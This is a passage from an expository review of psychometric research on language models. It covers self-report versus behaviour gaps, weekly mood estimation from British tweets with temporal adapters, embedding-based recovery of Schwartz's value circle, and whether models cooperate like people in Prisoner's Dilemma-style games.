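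The comparison with base models needs care because developers haven't trained these models to answer questions, and many of their replies were poor. An average near zero may therefore mean that a model has no coherent position rather than a moderate one.

The study also gives a reason to be cautious about the method in *AI Psychometrics*. Most of the answers were free text, so the researchers needed a program to label them as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. They first tried zero-shot classification with BART, but its labels matched their own poorly. After they trained it on 1,320 hand-labelled answers, its accuracy score roughly doubled to 0.93 for the labels it was most confident about, and they discarded the other third of the data. *AI Psychometrics* also relied on zero-shot classification, without human labels to check it against, though scoring a questionnaire item is a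 different task from labelling a free-text answer.

### Do models behave as their answers suggest?

A questionnaire that measures something odd could still be useful if it predicted what a model does. Pellert and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that researchers had not yet established how the traits these questionnaires measure affect behaviour in practice. The evidence since then has been mostly discouraging.

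Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questions about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. This made the test fairer, since questionnaires written for people might cover the wrong things. He gave the questions to 25 models and had 151 people rate samples of the same models' writing. The average correlation between a model's answers and the human ratings was 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18).

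Human raters and a panel of AI judges agreed with each other at 0.51, so their ratings had some value. The questionnaire partly matched the human ratings only on wordiness, where the correlation was 0.40, though with 25 models even this could be chance. For caution, the correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, scored as far less guarded than average on the questionnaire, but people rated its writing as slightly more guarded than average.

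Questions about a specific task can predict a model's behaviour better than broad personality questionnaires. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on risk-taking, honesty, giving in to other people's opinions, and implicit bias. They varied each model's settings and instructions and checked whether its answers and behaviour changed together. Big Five scores predicted almost nothing on the first three tasks, with correlations of at most 0.07. Answers to questions about the particular task, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a card game, had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour. Broad traits don't predict specific behaviour well in people either, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20, so the weak results for models are partly due to the Big Five itself.

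The 0.40 link holds only when the questions and the task are in the same conversation, where the model's earlier answers are still part of its input. When the researchers separated the two, the link disappeared for giving in to other people's opinions. For implicit bias it reversed, and models that stated a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes gave more stereotyped responses. An employer who wants to know how a model will treat job applicants would learn more from giving it applications that differ only in the applicant's gender than from a questionnaire.

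## Comparing language models with human data

Nobody knows what a language model's true extraversion score is, so it's hard to tell whether a questionnaire has measured it correctly. In three lines of work from 2024 and 2025, Pellert and his co-authors gave models tasks whose results can be compared with human data. The tasks were to reproduce a country's changing mood, how people's answers to a questionnaire correlate, and the choices people make in simple games.

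### A separate add-on for each week of tweets

Georg Ahnert of the University of Mannheim led the work on mood. Language models learn from text written over many years, so a model's answer about how people feel isn't tied to a particular date. Ahnert, Pellert, Garcia and Strohmaier wanted answers for particular weeks. In a short early paper, *Britain's Mood, Entailed Weekly* (Ahnert, Pellert and colleagues, 2024), they described the idea as work in progress that still needed validation. *Extracting Affect Aggregates from Longitudinal Social Media Data with Temporal Adapters* (Ahnert, Pellert and colleagues, 2024) then tested the idea against the weekly YouGov survey that Garcia's team had used in its study of British tweets.

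They collected the posts of 21,576 British Twitter users from November 2019 to June 2020, about 385,000 tweets a week. For each of the 35 weeks, they trained an adapter, a small add-on for a language model, to predict the next word in that week's tweets. The language model was Llama 3 8B, which Meta had made freely available. Its original weights, the numbers that training normally adjusts, stayed fixed while the adapter's weights changed. Each adapter had less than 1% as many weights as the model and took about 20 minutes to train.

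To get an answer for a given week, the researchers attach that week's adapter and present YouGov's question about people's mood, followed by "I felt scared". They record the probability the model assigns to the word "scared", and do the same for the other 11 feelings in the survey. If the probability rises from 2% in January to 3% in March, they count that as a rise in fear. The 3% doesn't mean that 3% of people were scared, because the level depends heavily on the model's original training. Researchers can therefore use the method to track one feeling over time, but not to tell whether people were more scared than bored.

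Six of the 12 feelings had a strong positive correlation with the survey: happy, sad, scared, frustrated, bored and energetic. Optimism had a strong negative correlation. The other five, stressed, lonely, content, inspired and apathetic, were only weakly correlated with the survey, positively or negatively. Ahnert and his co-authors suggest that these five are longer-lasting moods, which people may not express much on social media. But boredom could also fit that description, and it had a strong positive correlation.

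Comparing the adapters with a conventional emotion classifier helps locate the errors. The classifier covered only four of the 12 feelings and did about as well on those as the adapters. Like the adapters, it had a strong negative correlation for optimism, so the problem probably lies in how people express optimism on Twitter, not in the adapters. Both methods also showed a second peak in fear around 1 June 2020, when the government was lifting some restrictions, but the survey did not. The Twitter users may have been more worried than the country as a whole.

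Two further checks support the method. The results for "scared" and "sad" were similar when the researchers replaced YouGov's question with items from an established psychological questionnaire. They also trained adapters on mixtures of tweets that people had labelled as happy or sad. The probability of "sad" rose with the share of sad tweets, although results varied a lot between training runs.

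The agreement with the survey is less certain than the reported significance levels suggest. The 35 weeks include the early pandemic spike that also made Garcia's results for fear hard to interpret, and the researchers smoothed both series with a three-week average. Two smooth series can easily correlate by chance. The significance test compares the real result with results from shuffled weeks, but shuffling breaks up the slow movements that cause chance correlations, so the test can underestimate how likely they are. The researchers also compared settings, such as the length of training, partly by how well the answers matched the survey. Garcia's team had preregistered its study to guard against this.

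The main advantage of adapters is that researchers can ask a new question without labelling tweets or retraining anything. In the first version of the paper, the team tried this with a question about whether the National Health Service would get better or worse. The correlations were positive but unreliable, with only nine monthly surveys to compare. In the conference version (Ahnert, Pellert and colleagues, 2025), estimated disapproval of the government followed the survey closely, and estimated attitudes to the health service and to Boris Johnson followed it moderately well.

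### The wording of 57 questions

*AI Psychometrics* used a 57-item questionnaire to assess what values a model has. In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) used the same questionnaire to test whether a model could identify, from the wording alone, which items people tend to answer in similar ways.

The questionnaire measures 19 values with three items each. In the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, the values form a circle. Neighbouring values, such as achievement and power, are compatible, and opposite values conflict, so people who care a lot about conformity tend to care less about independence. Researchers normally need answers from many people to see this pattern, but Pellert and colleagues used embeddings instead.

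An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so researchers can measure how alike two questionnaire items are by correlating their lists. The authors compare each position in the list to one person who has rated every item. An old laptop could produce the embeddings for the whole questionnaire in under 20 minutes.

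Raw embeddings rarely correlate negatively, even for sentences with opposing meanings. "It is important to him to obey rules" and "It is important to him to be free" express opposing values, but both are short English sentences about what matters to someone. The embeddings capture these similarities, which outweigh the difference in values. Other researchers had dealt with this problem by retraining a model on sentences labelled as contradictory, or by ignoring the sign of the correlation.

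Pellert and colleagues found a simpler solution, which they call SQuID (Survey and Questionnaire Item Embeddings Differentials). They average the embeddings of all 57 items and subtract this average from each one:

$$y_i' = y_i - \bar{y}, \qquad \bar{y} = \frac{1}{57}\sum_{i=1}^{57} y_i$$

For example, suppose four invented items each have an embedding of three numbers. The first number stands for everything the items share, the second for independence and the third for obedience. (Real embeddings have far more numbers, and few have such a clear meaning.) The average of the four embeddings is (5, 0.5, 0.5).

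| Item | Raw embedding | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, −0.5) |
| B | (5, 0.8, 0.2) | (0, 0.3, −0.3) |
| C | (5, 0.2, 0.8) | (0, −0.3, 0.3) |
| D | (5, 0, 1) | (0, −0.5, 0.5) |

Before subtraction, A and D correlate at 0.93 because they share the large first number. Afterwards they correlate at −1, while A and B correlate at +1.

But negative correlations are not evidence that the method works. After subtraction the embeddings add up to zero, so they can't all point in the same direction. Even sentences with no opposed meanings would come out with some negative correlations. For the same reason, the wider range of correlations that SQuID produced in three personality questionnaires is weak evidence for Pellert and colleagues' suggestion that it applies beyond values. The method works only if the right items end up as opposites. To test this, they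 compared the results for the values questionnaire with data from people in 49 countries.

For each of the 171 possible pairs of the 19 values, Pellert and colleagues compared how closely the two values were related in the embeddings and in people's answers. The two sets of figures correlated at 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.80), so the embeddings explain 55% of the variation in the human figures. The interval is probably too narrow because the pairs overlap, with each value appearing in 18 of them.

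They also used the correlations to map the values, much as one could map cities from a table of the distances between them. The result was roughly the circle that Schwartz's theory predicts. They turned and flipped it to fit the human map as closely as possible, then measured the match along each of its two directions. They got 0.88 and 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match, which they call fair.

The paper's full title ends with "on par with human data". The best support for this claim is internal consistency, which measures how strongly the three items for each value correlate. It averaged 0.77 for the best model and 0.70 for people. Random numbers scored −0.05, so subtracting the average doesn't create consistency by itself. The other four models scored lower than people, between 0.57 and 0.67.

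A higher consistency score than people's is also not clearly better. In human data, consistency means that someone who agrees with one item tends to agree with the others, whereas in embeddings it means that the items are similar as texts, and psychologists wrote them to express the same idea. The best model's highest score, 0.92, was for the value of caring about nature, whose items are likely to share words. The 0.74 is more informative because it concerns relations between different values.

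The questionnaire and the theory behind it are freely available online, so the models may have memorised them. Pellert and colleagues acknowledge this but don't consider it crucial, partly because they never told the models what they were trying to reconstruct. This reply is not very convincing, because a model trained on many papers about Schwartz's circle could have learned which values conflict, even if nobody told it the purpose of the test. A new, unpublished questionnaire would be a better check.

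Pellert and colleagues also point out that reverse-scored items are a problem, because a scorer can easily flip a person's rating but nobody knows how to do the equivalent with an embedding. They suggest subtracting separate averages from the ordinary and the reversed items, but they haven't tested this. They want embeddings to complement studies of people, who would still have to provide the data for checking the embeddings.

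### Copying an experiment from a games festival

A model gets much less help from the text when it chooses between two options labelled A and B than when it answers a questionnaire. Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, tested whether models make such choices the way people do. Andrea Cera Palatsi led the study, and Pellert was the corresponding author.

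They copied an experiment from a games festival in Barcelona in December 2014. More than 500 visitors played on tablets against random opponents. Both players chose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and each game lasted one round. The options appeared as colours, so the words couldn't influence anyone, and players earned lottery tickets according to their points:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
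|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 10 points | *S* points |
| **You defect** | *T* points | 5 points |

*S* ranged from 0 to 10 and *T* from 5 to 15, which gives 121 games. Most belong to one of four types that game theorists have studied for decades.

The standard prediction for such games is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma (*T* above 10, *S* below 5), a player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does, so the equilibrium is for both to defect, even though both would get more if both cooperated. In the Harmony Game (*T* below 10, *S* above 5), the equilibrium is for both to cooperate. The Stag Hunt (*T* below 10, *S* below 5) has one equilibrium in which both cooperate and another in which both defect.

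In the Snowdrift Game (*T* above 10, *S* above 5), it's best to do the opposite of the other player. Strangers who choose simultaneously can't arrange this, so the usual prediction is that each chooses at random, cooperating with a probability that depends on the payoffs. If *S* is 8 and *T* is 12, that probability is 60%. Against such an opponent, cooperating earns 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2 points on average, and defecting earns 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 5 = 9.2, so neither player gains by switching.

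Cera Palatsi and her co-authors had three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B) each play every game 20 times. With the original instructions for visitors, the models played as if they could influence future rounds, though there were none, or defected to "beat" the other player even when this lost them points. The researchers therefore changed the instructions to stress that there was only one round and that only a player's own points mattered. They also removed words such as "opponent" that a model might associate with game theory textbooks.

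How the models answered mattered just as much. When Llama had to reply with a single label, its choices looked almost random. They became more orderly when Llama could write a long answer and Qwen extracted the choice from it. The human pattern appeared clearly only after the researchers also guided Llama through the reasoning step by step and used Qwen to remove answers with logical or arithmetic mistakes.

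The table compares the final results with those of people, who cooperated 48% of the time. The "typical difference" is the square root of the average squared difference in cooperation rates across the 121 games.

| | Average cooperation | Correlation with people | Typical difference from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 40% | 0.89 | 18 points |
| Qwen | 57% | 0.79 | 25 points |
| Mistral | 72% | 0.70 | 30 points |
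| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 0.78 | 31 points |

Llama's behavior was closest to people's and predicted it better than the Nash equilibrium did. Qwen's was closer to the equilibrium, with a correlation of 0.93. The researchers suggest that Llama may have learned to imitate people, while Qwen may have been trained on more game theory or reasoned better about the payoffs.

Nash equilibrium is a fairly weak baseline, however, because economists have long known that people depart from it. The team behind the festival experiment had already sorted its players into five types. About 20% were optimists, who cooperated when *T* was below 10, and 21% were pessimists, who cooperated when *S* was above 5. Another 30% were "envious" and cooperated only when *S* was at least as high as *T*, so that the other player couldn't come out ahead. About 17% always cooperated, and the remaining 12% had no clear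 strategy. A forecast based on this mix of types would be harder for Llama to beat, but a fair test would need new games, since the types come from the old ones.

Llama also cooperated much more when *S* was at least as high as *T*, the dividing line that defines the envious players. This is odd because the prompt specified that only its own points counted. Two sets of choices may therefore match in their overall pattern but be made for different reasons.

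The researchers simulated 320 new games in which *S* and *T* ranged from 0 to 20. Llama again cooperated most when *S* was at least as high as *T*. When *S* was lower than *T*, it cooperated less if *T* was above 10, and its choices looked random if both were near zero. In a new game where *S* is 15 and *T* is 20, the Nash equilibrium predicts 50% cooperation. The mix of five types predicts 44%, if the players without a clear strategy cooperate half the time. Llama's pattern suggests less cooperation in games like this.

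Cera Palatsi and colleagues preregistered an experiment in which people would play the new games. Its result will be more informative than the models' match with human results on the old games, because the researchers refined the prompts through many rounds of trial and error. The new games also remove much of the concern that the models had memorised human results, since none existed yet.

### A repeated game with a different result

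A later study found much less resemblance between models and people. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) tested five open models, including the same versions of Llama and Qwen, over 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The partner stayed the same in one condition, while in the other the prompt told the model that its partner would change from round to round.

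People in an earlier experiment with the same payoffs had cooperated in 56.1% of rounds with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing partners. This makes sense, because a partner who stays can reward cooperation later. None of the models reproduced the pattern. Qwen cooperated in every round of both conditions. Gemma's rate fell only from 93% to 88%, and Llama cooperated *more* when partners changed. Phi did too, rising from 28.0% to 50.0%. (Gao and Raffo say that Phi came relatively close to people with fixed partners, but its 28.0% is about half the human rate.)

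Qwen's results are the most surprising, since it had stayed close to the Nash equilibrium in the study by Cera Palatsi and colleagues. Repeating the game explains part of this. If two players don't know which round is the last, they can be in equilibrium when each cooperates for as long as the other does, because a player who defects once would lose the benefits of later cooperation. The prompt mentioned only "many rounds", so Qwen's cooperation with a fixed partner may have been rational. This doesn't explain why it also cooperated every time when partners changed.

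The labels might affect how cooperative a model appears. In Gao and Raffo's prompt, cooperating was always "B", for blue, and always came first in the list. A model biased toward the first option, or toward the letter B, would look like one that always cooperates. Cera Palatsi and colleagues guarded against this by randomly switching which label meant cooperation.

Gao and Raffo also required one-character answers, the format in which Llama's choices had looked almost random in the earlier study. Their prompt told the models to act as a human with limited ability to calculate, whereas the earlier study's prompt had called them a helpful assistant. Gao and Raffo ran each model only once per condition, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

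These differences could explain most of the disagreement, and the two studies also test different things. A correlation of 0.89 across 121 single-round games shows that Llama's cooperation rises and falls with the payoffs much as people's does, but single-round games can't show whether Llama responds to a partner's past behaviour as people do. Anyone who wants to use a model in place of human players should still worry about how much the results depend on the prompt and the answer format. Repeating the 100-round game many times, with long answers and shuffled labels, would help separate the effect of the format from a real difference between models and people.
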